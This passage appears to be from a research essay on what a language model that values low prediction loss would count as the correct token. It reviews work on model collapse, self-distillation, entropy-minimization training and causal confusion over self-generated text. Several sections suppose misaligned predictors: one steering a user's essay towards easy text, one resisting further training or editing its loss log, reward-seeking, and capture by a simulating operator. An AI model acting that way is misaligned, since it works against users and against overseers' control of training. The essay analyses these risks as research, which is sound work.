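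At a temperature of 2, a consequence-blind predictor that keeps matching its last round of samples moves towards giving the three tokens equal probability, where its expected loss is 1.10 nats. A predictor that accounts for its effect on the samples still does best by putting all the probability on one token, because the program then always draws that token, whatever the temperature.

Something like these corrections happens when developers train a model on text that it or an earlier version wrote. This can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) credits Shumailov and colleagues with showing, in theory and in experiments, that models fitting bell curves degenerate in this way. The paper then works out how the result depends on temperature. In its setting, a model starts with an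 outside dataset, adds an output of its own, and trains again on everything collected so far.

At a temperature of 1, the model's probabilities do not change on average, in line with the zero gradient. Individual samples still shift them by chance, because each sample adds weight to the output the model produced. Under favourable assumptions about training errors, the total drift is limited. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, the dataset starts with 50 copies of each, and the model fits it perfectly. The final share of either output will typically be within about five percentage points of a half. With 5,000 copies of each, it will typically be within half a point.

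At temperatures other than 1, Marchi and colleagues prove that the information in the original dataset eventually disappears if training is accurate enough. Above 1, some outputs may vanish, and the model ends up producing the rest equally often. Below 1, the model ends up producing a single output from almost any starting point. This collapse can be extremely slow, because each new output changes the growing dataset less than the one before.

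Even at a temperature of 1, models trained on their predecessors' samples can lose variety if the old data is thrown away. Suppose each new model is fitted to only 100 samples from the previous one. The chance that two draws from the model differ then falls by 1% per generation on average, and eventually only one output survives. Which one survives is random, though outputs that were more common at the start are more likely to.

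Adding new human text can stabilize the process. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which new human data arrives alongside the model's own output in *Preventing Model Collapse*. Their equation can be solved for the three-token example, with people writing the tokens 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and a temperature of 0.5. If half the new data is human, a model that starts from the human proportions settles at about 71%, 18% and 11%, which is distorted but not collapsed. If 90% is human, it settles at about 52%, 29% and 19%.

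The 2026 paper's main result is that guaranteeing stability takes more human data than an earlier analysis suggested. That analysis measured error by ordinary geometric distance, which becomes misleading when there are many possible outputs. For example, two models that share no outputs, each spreading its probability evenly over half of 10,000 possibilities, are only 0.02 apart by that measure. The theorem gives a sufficient amount of human data but doesn't show that a smaller amount would fail.

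The mathematics would be the same for an urn of coloured balls from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. At temperatures other than 1, the person would have to draw with a bias. The urn has no goal in either case, so none of this requires a model that cares about its loss.

### Training on one's own samples can help

A model trained on its own samples can also improve instead of collapsing, at least over a single round. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected about 10,000 programming problems and sampled one solution to each from the model they were going to train. They removed empty and one-line responses but did not check whether any solution was correct. Then they trained the model on these solutions with ordinary log loss. All six models they tested improved. In the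 best result, Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from solving 42.4% of the problems in a coding benchmark on the first attempt to solving 55.3%.

This is consistent with the zero gradient because the researchers changed the sampling temperature and usually removed the least likely tokens before each draw, so the samples did not follow the model's own probabilities. They split the training loss into parts, one of which reshapes the probabilities among the remaining tokens. That part vanishes at a temperature of 1. If the program also keeps all the tokens, the model that produced the samples already has the lowest possible average loss on them, so training on them does not change it in any systematic way.

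Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some positions only one token is right, and the model could sample a wrong one from a long tail of unlikely tokens, while at others, such as the start of a function, several approaches could work. Training on samples without the tail makes the mistakes less likely, and a higher temperature can then vary the approach without reintroducing them. No temperature setting raised the original Qwen model's score above 43.5%.

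An extreme test supports the idea that it matters little whether the samples are correct. At a temperature of 2 with no tokens removed, about 62% of the sampled solutions contained no usable code, and many turned into gibberish halfway through. Training on them still raised the score to 48.1%, as long as the program removed unlikely tokens when the model was tested. However, *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training a model on its own unfiltered output can make it worse, and that having the model check its solutions first gives better results.

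These experiments used the loss on the samples to change the sampling probabilities. Researchers judged success by whether the programs worked, which low loss on the model's own text does not guarantee.

### Easy passages

Over a whole passage, a model's expected self-scored loss is the sum of the expected entropies at each position. Early tokens affect that sum through their own loss and through their influence on the text that follows.

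Suppose the essay about Australia could continue in two ways. The model could quote the national anthem, which it knows almost by heart, at an expected cost of 2 nats for the rest of the passage. Or it could describe an imaginary beach, at a cost of 150. If p is the probability that it starts on the anthem, the expected total is

H(p) + 2p + 150(1 − p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the choice between the two. At p = 0.5 the total is 76.7 nats, and at p = 1 it is 2. A predictor that cared only about the present token would be equally content with certainty about either opening. One that cared about the total would choose the anthem, even if the user had asked for the beach.

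The argument depends on the model's later predictions staying as they are. If the model could also make itself certain of every later token, it could describe the beach with zero loss, always in the same words, and the two openings would have equal loss again. Steering towards easily predicted text therefore matters most when something limits the model's control over what comes later. The network itself might impose that limit, or the loss might include a user's replies, so that some of the labels come from outside the model.

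The best policy for keeping loss low also depends on whether the losses are added or averaged. Every uncertain token increases the total, so the way to keep it low is to stop as soon as possible, whereas predictable filler lowers the average. For example, ten tokens at 1 nat each have a total loss of 10 nats and an average of 1. Adding 90 filler tokens at 0.01 nats each raises the total to 10.9 but lowers the average to about 0.11. A predictor that aimed for a low total on its own text could therefore write almost nothing, while one that aimed for a low average could write a great deal of repetitive text.

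### Rewarding a model for its own certainty

Several groups have trained models to lower this kind of loss, hoping that confident answers would more often be correct. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 35,000 mathematics prompts and another on 25,000 coding prompts, all without answers.

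They compared three methods. The first samples a passage and then lowers the entropy of the prediction at each position, taking the text before it as given. Its gradient makes each prediction sharper but gives early tokens no credit for making later ones easier to predict. The other two use reinforcement learning, in which the reward for a passage affects every token, so early tokens do get that credit. In one, the reward is the log probability the model gave to its own passage, which is minus the total self-scored loss. In the other, it is minus the sum of the entropies at each position.

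| Training | Correct answers used? | Mathematics (average %) | Coding (average %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers (RLOO) | Yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Lowering entropy directly | No | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| Rewarding the log probability of the passage | No | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| Rewarding low entropy at each position | No | 42.9 | 27.0 |

The rewards for certainty worked nearly as well as a reward for correct answers. The gains were smaller for a Llama model that was weaker at mathematics. The method produced no gain on a test of reasoning about individual people's values, where confidence is a poor guide to quality. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method brings out abilities the model already has.

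Similarly, *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports gains comparable to those of large-scale reinforcement learning after training on a single unlabelled example, and attributes them to a rearrangement of existing knowledge. A later version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, used about ten training steps, which could hardly teach a model much mathematics from one example. The researchers had trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on text that excluded the test material, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the gains.

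Improvement after training with the entropy reward is also weak evidence that greater certainty helped. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) notes that even random or spurious rewards have improved some base models (models that have had only pretraining).

With longer training, a model can become more confident while becoming less accurate. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with rewards that came only from the model itself. One reward was for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to the same problem. At first the model improved about as fast as one rewarded for correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse across a wide range of training settings, and even the most stable combination of settings failed after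 about 1,000 steps. Agarwal and colleagues may not have seen the same decline partly because they stopped their reinforcement learning early, based on results on a validation set.

The majority reward applies to answers instead of tokens. An idealized update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant, which is larger when the penalty for departing from the previous model is smaller. If the constant is 2.72, an answer with a probability of 40% rises to 64% after one update and 83% after two. A proof by He and colleagues shows that the answer's probability approaches 1 as long as it keeps its majority and training keeps making it more likely. The different ways of wording that answer keep their relative probabilities, so a model can give the same answer almost every time while still varying how it reaches it.

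Their comparison of rewards also fits the arithmetic of totals and averages. The responses became too short when they rewarded the probability of the whole response, which shrinks with every extra token. When they instead rewarded measures of certainty averaged over the tokens, the model filled its responses with repeated text.

In a smaller experiment, they trained the model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding high average log probability. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In the other three, the model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. But training on problems where the favoured response was mostly wrong could correct the model's answers to two other problems. Becoming more certain in general seems to have helped the model wherever it already leaned towards the right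 answer.

Training rewarded low self-scored loss in these experiments, so they are a natural place to look for a model that has low loss as a goal. But they don't show that any model acquired this goal, because a network with no representation of its own loss would have changed in the same way. To show that a model valued low loss, researchers would need evidence from its choices, such as the model taking a new, unrewarded route to easier text when one becomes available.

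### Chatbots are easier for themselves to predict

Ordinary chatbot training also makes models more predictable to themselves, although the training doesn't directly reward this. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using Llama 2, OLMo and their descendants, which are now old. When a chatbot version continued its own text, its most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models.

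The chatbot versions were worse at predicting text written by others, including collections of chatbot conversations, and remained worse after further training on the kind of text used in the test. They also repeated themselves across responses. The researchers sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts, and on average the most common run of ten words or word pieces appeared in 60% of a chatbot's responses to a prompt.

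Language models' low loss on their own text follows partly from how loss is defined. At a temperature of 1, saying that a model predicts itself better is the same as saying that it writes less randomly. This match is only approximate for Li and colleagues, who removed some unlikely tokens before sampling. They also adjusted a chatbot's sampling until its text was about as varied as a base model's, and still found the base model less confident, so less varied wording can't fully explain the difference.

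They suggest that a system needs to predict its own later behaviour to write a long, coherent answer, and that the repeated phrases act as a kind of outline. If so, predictability would help a model produce good answers, and the model could be predictable without valuing predictability for its own sake. A simpler possibility is that people preferred certain kinds of response and training made those more likely. We can't tell from the measurements which explanation is right.

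The figures for the base models are evidence against one version of the hypothesis, in which the predictor scores itself on its own samples and takes account of its influence on them. Such a predictor could get a loss of zero by writing the same token forever. Models whose most likely token has an average probability well below 0.7 are far from that easy optimum, so they are probably not pursuing this goal with any competence. The figures are not evidence against a predictor that also treats the sampled token as correct but ignores its influence on what is sampled.

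## If the correct token is the one the training data would contain

In pretraining, every label comes from the training data. A loss-valuing predictor might keep that standard when it writes, so that the correct next token of the essay about Australia is the one that comes next in the data. But the essay isn't in the data, so this could mean several things:

- The standard might be the corpus itself, the finite collection of text that the model trained on.
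- It might be the process that produced the corpus, which could have produced other text.
- It might be the label that the training program would use if the essay so far were a training example.

Where these standards identify a correct token, a prediction can fail to match it, even at a temperature of 1. A model that wrote "the" forever would score very poorly against any text resembling its training data.

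### Most long passages are not in the corpus

With a finite corpus, the obvious way to find the correct probabilities is to count. If N(x) is the number of times the prefix x occurs, and N(xy) is the number of times the token y follows it, then

P(y | x) = N(xy) / N(x)

Suppose "The capital of Australia is" occurs 1,000 times in the training data and "Canberra" follows in 950 of them. The correct probability for "Canberra" is 950/1,000, or 0.95. If the prefix never occurs, the probability is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Formal definitions of language models have the same restriction. For example, *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) defines the probabilities of a prefix's completions only when the prefix has a probability above zero.

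Almost no long prefix that a model has written itself occurs in its training data. For *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024), Merrill, Elazar and Smith generated 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each with Pythia-12B, an older model, and searched for their contents in its training corpus of 334 billion tokens. 93% of the ten-token sequences and 99% of the 100-token sequences were not in the corpus. For text that people wrote after the corpus was complete, the figures were 98% and 100%.

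The exceptions are mostly stock text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the output of three newer models with their complete pretraining data. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, fewer than 1% of outputs contained a run of 50 or more tokens from the corpus. With no prompt, one of the models, OLMo 3, produced such a run in 41% of outputs, and most of the long matches the researchers inspected were coding exercises and other code. The corpus may therefore supply a next token when a model recites a software licence, but it will rarely do so for an essay a user has just requested.

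Small formatting differences can also make exact matching fail. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break changes the token sequence, and that a search for a 140-word paragraph typically finds nothing.

One remedy is to drop tokens from the start of the prefix until the rest occurs in the corpus. Merrill and colleagues found that in text generated by Pythia-12B, the longest match ending at a given token averaged about six tokens. Six tokens would cover "The capital of Australia is", and "Canberra" would probably be the most common continuation, but the user's request and the rest of the essay would be ignored. If the model has already written "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the few places where that sentence occurs in the corpus might be lists of common errors, in which the next word is often "False". Keeping more or fewer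 tokens could change which token counts as correct, and the corpus does not determine how many to keep.

Another remedy is to mix in a little text from elsewhere. Let c be the corpus probabilities, r the probabilities in some other source, and ε the share of the mixture that comes from that source. If the prefix x has a probability of zero in the corpus but not in the other source, then

P(y | x) = [(1 − ε)c(xy) + εr(xy)] / [(1 − ε)c(x) + εr(x)] = r(xy) / r(x)

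Both corpus terms are zero, so ε cancels, and the other source determines the whole answer even if it makes up only one part in a trillion. The text after the Sydney sentence will probably build on the mistake if that source consists of school essays, and fix it if the source consists of corrected drafts.

Philosophers disagree about how much this restriction matters. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that a conditional probability can be well defined even when its condition has probability zero, so the ratio can't be what conditional probability means. He would take conditional probability as basic and treat the ratio as a constraint on it when the condition has a probability above zero. Myrvold (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, concludes that probabilities conditional on zero-probability propositions are mostly not worth the trouble they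 cause. Even if Hájek is right, his view doesn't help a predictor whose standard is the corpus. It allows a correct probability for "As" after an essay that the corpus doesn't contain, but the corpus doesn't constrain that probability.

### The camera

The process that produced the corpus could also have produced other text, just as a die that hasn't shown a six in ten rolls still has a definite chance of showing one. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) distinguishes the true distribution over texts, which is unknown and complex, from the finite datasets that researchers use to approximate it.

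Hubinger and colleagues compare the process to a camera, meaning any procedure that turns the state of the world into data. A language model's camera includes everything that leads people to put text on the internet, the programs that collect the text, the filters that discard some of it, and the software that splits the rest into tokens. In their view, a model that predicts well has learned both how the world works and how its camera records it.

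The way training data is collected and filtered can change which token is correct. Suppose that 80% of the essays people might write containing the Sydney sentence carry on as if it were true, and 20% correct it straight away. A developer then applies a quality filter that keeps 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. Of the essays that reach the corpus, 31% carry on and 69% correct the sentence. A predictor should therefore favour "As" if it is judged against what people write, but "Actually" if it is judged against what reaches the corpus.

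It is also unclear how much of the process can vary. Changing only the collection date would have led the programs to slightly different web pages, but almost certainly not to this essay, so its probability would still be practically zero. The essay has a reasonable chance of existing only if we imagine people writing different things, but they could have done so in many ways, and there is no standard way to rerun the history of the internet as there is to reroll a die.

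Even if the "camera", meaning the process that collects the training data, is well defined, the text it would record after a request for an essay might not be an essay. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training data can contain collections of prompts. In such a collection, another request may follow a request for a short essay about Australia. A model that faithfully predicts what the camera would record could therefore respond to the user by asking for an essay about Japan.

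### If this were training

Hubinger and colleagues observe that "what is in the training set", the obvious standard for an agent that minimizes its cross-entropy loss, isn't well defined when people are using the model and no such set exists for the new text. They therefore describe such an agent as tracking "what data points are in the training set, conditional on being in training". If the essay so far were a training example, the training program would have a label to compare the prediction with.

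The answer depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the label might come from a school pupil's essay. In instruction tuning, the example would be a suitable response to a request, so it probably wouldn't contain the Sydney sentence. If it did, a correction would be more likely to follow. In reinforcement learning, there would usually be no correct next token. "Being in training" doesn't determine which stage the predictor should imagine.

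Imagining the text in the corpus also requires deciding what else to change. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) distinguishes two ways to reason about something that did not happen. In an interventional counterfactual, a small violation of the causal laws brings the event about, and its causes stay as they were. In a backtracking counterfactual, the causal laws stay the same, so the causes may have to be different.

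Suppose an encyclopedia article in the corpus says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. If an intervention changed "Canberra" to "Sydney" in the finished file, the next sentence would still describe Canberra, because the writer never saw the change. If the intervention happened while the writer was typing, the writer might notice the word and correct it. Backtracking assumes no intervention, so the most likely explanation of the sentence is that the writer thought Sydney was the capital and would go on to describe it as the seat of government. The text could have ended up in the corpus in any of these ways, but they lead to different labels.

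Philosophers draw a related distinction between supposing that something *is* true and supposing that it *had been* true. Eva, Shear and Fitelson take conditionalization as the standard rule for the first and imaging as the standard rule for the second. Conditionalization keeps the possibilities that fit the supposition and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1. Imaging moves each possibility's probability to the nearest possibility in which the supposition holds.

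Suppose 90% of the texts about Australia are reference articles and 10% are school essays. The mistake appears in 0.1% of the articles and 9% of the essays. A correction immediately follows it in 80% of the articles that contain it, but in only 5% of such essays. Under conditionalization, a text with the mistake has a 91% chance of being a school essay, so the chance that a correction comes next is about 12%. If imaging adds the mistake to each text but keeps articles as articles and essays as essays, the mix stays at 90% and 10%, and the chance of a correction is 72.5%.

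Gebharter (2026) offers a causal account that covers both kinds of supposition and justifies the usual rule for each. So neither rule is simply a mistake, and a predictor that asks what the label would be still has to settle which question it is asking. Hubinger and colleagues mostly have the first in mind. In one of their examples, learning that someone will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow strongly implies that it is there today. On the same reasoning, a predictor should infer which circumstances would most likely have put the text into its data. (Whether a model should reason this way about text it wrote itself is a separate matter.)

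### The past gives no reason to steer

A predictor can't lower its loss on existing text by making the text easier to predict, because its predictions don't change the text. It could do so if it were scored on its own samples.

Suppose the essay could turn to the national anthem or to an imaginary beach, and that half the matching training documents do each. As before, the rest of the passage costs 2 nats after the anthem and 150 after the beach. If the model gives the anthem a probability of p, its expected total loss on the documents is

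−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p) + 76

The later text has an average loss of 76 nats regardless of p. The total loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 76.7 nats. Raising p to 0.99 increases the total to 78.3 nats, because half the documents still describe the beach.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses the same reasoning to argue that pretraining on human text is consequence-blind, in that it never rewards the model for making the document itself easier to predict. The essay adds that training does encourage the model to prepare for later tokens. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it begins to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, which are of little use for the next token but may help with later ones. This preparation lowers the loss over the whole document, so training favors it even when it makes the present prediction somewhat worse.

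The term "consequence-blind" comes from *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes. They apply it to oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, and distinguish being consequence-blind from answering questions about things the answer can't affect. A person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight can't influence the fight, but might still choose an answer to impress their friends. Similarly, a predictor with goals beyond minimizing its loss could choose its predictions about a fixed corpus for their effects. A predictor whose only goal was to match the corpus would have no reason to do this, even if it could predict that people would act on what it wrote.

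One of several conditions for this protection is that the predictor optimizes only its current prediction, or that its outputs don't affect which predictions it makes later. Training ensures that outputs don't affect later predictions, because the program always adds the real token to the prefix. During sampling, however, the model's outputs determine which prefixes it continues later, even if the correct continuation of every prefix is fixed.

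Suppose the model again gives the anthem a probability of 0.99, but now has to predict the continuation of whichever opening the program samples. Its expected loss on the opening is 2.3 nats, since the training data is still evenly divided. The later text adds 2 nats 99% of the time and 150 nats 1% of the time, or 3.5 on average. The total is 5.8 nats, compared with 76.7 for an honest prediction. A predictor that minimized its total loss would therefore still steer towards the anthem, even though it had no influence over the training data.

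Training on model-written text can also weaken the protection if the predictor's own output can reach the corpus that it counts as its standard. The predictor could then publish predictable text and benefit when a later collection includes it. Machine authorship alone doesn't create this problem, since text already collected when training starts is fixed, whoever wrote it. Whether data that doesn't exist yet can count depends on how the predictor understands its camera, the process that collects its data.

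A subtler difficulty arises if a model much like the predictor wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a model predicting another AI so similar to itself that the two will probably produce the same output. Such a model might infer that the other AI will have written the same thing it predicts, whatever that is. It would then treat nearly any prediction as correct, much as if it were predicting its own samples, even though its prediction can't affect the past. Rubi and Johannes count a predictor as fully consequence-blind only if it ignores this kind of connection as well as causal ones.

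Historical data can't show how a model will behave when these conditions fail. As Hubinger and colleagues note, the model's prediction never influenced the label in such data, so training doesn't reward the model for taking that influence into account. Training doesn't penalize the model for doing so either, because the data contains no cases in which the prediction should have had an influence and didn't.

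### A low number in the training log

A predictor might care about the loss that the training program records rather than how well its predictions match the text. During training, the recorded loss is usually low when the predictions match well, but a fault in the program, or someone tampering with it, could cause it to record a low loss for a bad prediction. This would satisfy a predictor that valued the recorded loss, but not one that valued accuracy.

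The two goals also differ when a user asks for the essay about Australia. A predictor whose goal is to match the label training would have supplied still has a target, even if an unclear one. A predictor whose goal is a low recorded loss may have no target, because the program that samples the essay calculates no loss. If the predictor is certain of this, "As", "Actually" and "the" serve its goal equally well, so something else, such as habits from training, must explain what it writes.

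This holds only if the predictor is certain that it is not in training. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that it is, its expected recorded loss is 1% of what it would be if it were sure it was in training, and the same prediction minimizes both. So if it has no other aims, it should predict exactly as it would in training. Real models may have no settled view on whether they are in training. OpenAI reports that models reasoning about how they are being assessed may use "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably, or waver between stated beliefs.

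A predictor with this goal might also try to influence its training, in a way that depends on how it combines the recorded losses. A predictor that minimizes the total would do best if nobody trained it again, because more training could only add to the total. One that minimizes the average might benefit from more training on easy text, and could try to get such text into a future corpus. Either predictor might change the recorded losses if it could edit the log.

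The closest parallel in AI safety research is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to get a high reward in reinforcement learning. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that this is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and leads to good training performance without unnecessary reasoning. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that seeking reward might not make sense in deployment, which could prompt a model to reflect and adopt more ambitious aims. The same could happen to a predictor once its loss is no longer recorded. This route to danger is possible, but the argument doesn't show that any model has taken it, and a model could equally continue writing as it did in training.

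### When someone else might control the data

So far the predictor has had a rough model of where its labels come from. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a general inductor, which treats the source as unknown. It keeps many hypotheses about the procedure that generates its data, perhaps including every procedure a computer could carry out. As it receives more data, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it well.

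One hypothesis is that the predictor's data comes from a simulation. Whoever runs the simulation could reproduce the real training data exactly up to some point and then supply whatever labels they liked. No amount of past data could rule this out, because the past data would be the same either way. If the predictor believes it is in such a simulation, it will predict the labels it expects the operator to choose, which Hubinger and colleagues call anthropic capture. They worry mainly that a hostile future AI might run many simulations of the predictor to influence what it writes in the real world.

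The predictor could reach this belief in two ways. Its prior might already treat simulations of it as common, in which case the prefix hardly matters. Or the prefix might be one that would be very unlikely in the real world. Suppose the predictor starts with a 0.1% probability that it is in a simulation, then receives a prefix to which it assigns a probability of one in a billion if the source is real and one in a thousand if the source is a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is in a simulation rises to 99.9%.

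The Sydney sentence would not have this effect, since people often make that mistake. But a predictor that already gave a high probability to being in a simulation would base its predictions on what the operator wanted rather than on what a pupil would write next. If it predicted that the operator wanted the essay to recommend a particular company, the correct next token would be the one that led to that recommendation.

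A fixed, physical camera avoids the problem. A predictor with such a camera might treat "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022" as the correct text. It can be unsure how developers collected the text, but it considers only physical processes that exist in the world. Even if it thought someone was simulating those websites elsewhere, the contents of the simulated sites would not affect what counts as correct. After the Sydney sentence, it would still predict how a document on the real websites would continue.

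Hubinger and colleagues doubt that careful prompting can prevent anthropic capture in a general inductor, because anything in the prompt could also appear in a simulation. Ordinary prompts would avoid raising the probability that the inductor assigns to being in a simulation, but they would not lower its initial value. A network might never represent the possibility, since it doesn't need to in order to predict well in training. But if it had learned a very general method of searching for explanations of its data, it would consider the simulation hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues think we would probably need to inspect a model's internal workings to be confident that it was free of the problem.

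## If the correct token is the one a human writer would choose next

A corpus rarely contains the essay that a model is writing, but a person can read the essay so far and choose the next word. A loss-valuing predictor might therefore treat the word a human writer would choose as the correct one. Its prediction could then be wrong even at a temperature of 1, because the writer's choice doesn't depend on what the program samples.

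But which writer? After "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the next words could come from several people:

- A pupil wrote the essay so far and believes that Sydney is the capital. The pupil probably goes on with "As the seat of government".
- A ghostwriter takes over the unfinished essay, knows that the capital is Canberra, and can only add to the text. The ghostwriter might write "Actually, the capital is Canberra", or change the subject.
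- An editor can also alter what is already there. The editor replaces "Sydney" with "Canberra" and goes on to describe Canberra.

A model that gives "As" a probability of 0.7 and "Actually" 0.1 predicts the pupil well and the ghostwriter badly. The editor provides no label after "Sydney", because the edited essay no longer contains that word, but does provide the label "Canberra" one position earlier. A model that can only add tokens can't replace a word as the editor does, so the closest it can come is a correction like the ghostwriter's.

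### Evidence or intervention

If the pupil wrote the sentence about Sydney, it is evidence of what the pupil believes, but not of what the ghostwriter believes, because the ghostwriter didn't write it. In the study of cause and effect, setting something from outside like this is called an intervention.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows why the difference matters with a game in which one box contains a prize and another a frog, each arrangement being equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the expert's games, all of which end with a prize. The records list the box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

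The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there and predicts a prize with certainty.

Now suppose the model plays the game itself. It samples a box from its own prediction and happens to get box 1. If it treats this pick as the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | box 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

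The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were there and if it were not. The model becomes certain of a prize, and it would have been just as certain had it picked box 2. But nobody who knew where the prize was had any part in the choice. Treating the pick as an intervention, written do(box 1), removes those two factors, because the expert's knowledge no longer explains the pick:

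P(prize in 1 | do(box 1)) = ½

Ortega and colleagues call the false certainty an auto-suggestive delusion. It raises prediction loss because the contents of the box come from outside the model. A model that gives the prize a probability of one has infinite loss whenever the box holds a frog, which is half the time. A model that gives the prize a probability of one half always has a loss of 0.69 nats.

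The error can build up over repeated choices. In another of their examples, a player chooses among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model picks machine 3 and wins nothing. That loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, by three. If the model also treats its own pick as an expert's, it multiplies those odds by six, so they double overall. The probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best then rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to 8%.

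Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it chose a wrong machine for most of two runs. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs. These six short runs are only an illustration, and the algebra does not depend on them.

The same reasoning applies whenever a human writer would have known something that the model doesn't. In the earlier mixture of reference articles and school essays, the chance of an immediate correction was about 12% if the Sydney sentence counts as evidence about who is writing, and 72.5% if it doesn't. Counting the sentence as evidence makes little difference when the rest of the text already shows what the writer knew. For example, if the user had clearly asked for a reference article, the chance of a correction would be 80% either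 way.

To reason this way, a model has to keep track of which tokens it wrote. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a word the model wrote and the same word from another source as different symbols. With three positions and two possible words at each, this gives 64 possible histories instead of 8, and training has to cover them all. Chatbot software marks which turns belong to the assistant, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. People wrote many of the assistant's replies in early instruction-tuning data, so the opening of such a reply was evidence of what its writer knew.

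This shows a drawback of the remedy that Hubinger and colleagues prefer, in which a model predicts how a prefix would continue on the internet, whoever wrote it. That rule treats every token as evidence of how the text would continue, so after a false statement, the correct next token is the one the pupil would write.

### Guesses that turn into facts

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the boxes game with money. An expert trader can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, perhaps from private information, and always makes a profit. A model trained only on the trades and profits learns, correctly, that the expert's trades succeed. When the model generates the trades itself, it can't tell which way the stock will move, so it loses money half the time, yet it still predicts a profit after every trade.

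They think the same thing can happen when a chatbot answers questions about a research paper. Suppose it doesn't know who wrote the paper and guesses "Maxwell", which it gave a 30% chance of being right. People who name an author in such a place have usually looked at the paper, so suppose they are right 95% of the time. If the chatbot treats its own guess as evidence, its confidence jumps from 30% to 95% even though it has learned nothing new about the paper, and it may go on to describe Maxwell's other work.

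A larger model would not necessarily avoid this, because the model's predictions about human writers are accurate. The mistake is applying them to text that no informed human wrote. The Sydney sentence is slightly different. The model had the geography right, giving "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, but it was uncertain what kind of writer it was predicting.

As a remedy, Douglas and colleagues propose training the model again on its own actions and their results. They tested this with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct settings in every game, while the other five varied. The players in the training data knew the whole code, so a small model trained on their games predicted that the lock would open even when it had only guessed the last five settings. The researchers then had the model play, labelled its failed attempts as failures, and trained it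 on the results. The model learned to predict failure, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predicted chance of success and the true chance, which they used to measure delusion, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16% to 17%.

This works only if the results come from outside the model. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text is just added to a web corpus, training the model on it will only confirm the model's delusions. The padlock program checked every attempt, but nobody checks most essays, and someone would have to look at the paper to correct the guess about Maxwell.

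Douglas and colleagues also describe a related problem, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the model misjudges who will write the rest of the text. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. The players in the training data choose at random, so a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, and a model asked to play like a winner will start with one two-thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would always choose two more and win, because every winner who started with a diamond did the same.

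A model asked for a correct proof might similarly avoid a promising first step because most people who take that step later go wrong. Repeatedly training the model on its own successes can fix this. In the card game, the chance of starting with a diamond rises from one-third to a half, then to two-thirds, then to four-fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that this kind of training approaches the best possible play if the original players made each possible move at least some of the time.

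They also tried this with tic-tac-toe. A model trained on every possible game, and asked to play like a winner, averaged 0.71 when it moved first against a random opponent, counting a draw as half a win. After two rounds of training on its own games, it averaged 0.83. Their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily, though they had predicted a steady fall only for the long run.

These improvements made the models worse at predicting human choices. After retraining, the card-game model no longer predicts what the original players would do, even the successful ones, so its loss would be higher if their choices were counted as correct.

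### When the label belongs to another text

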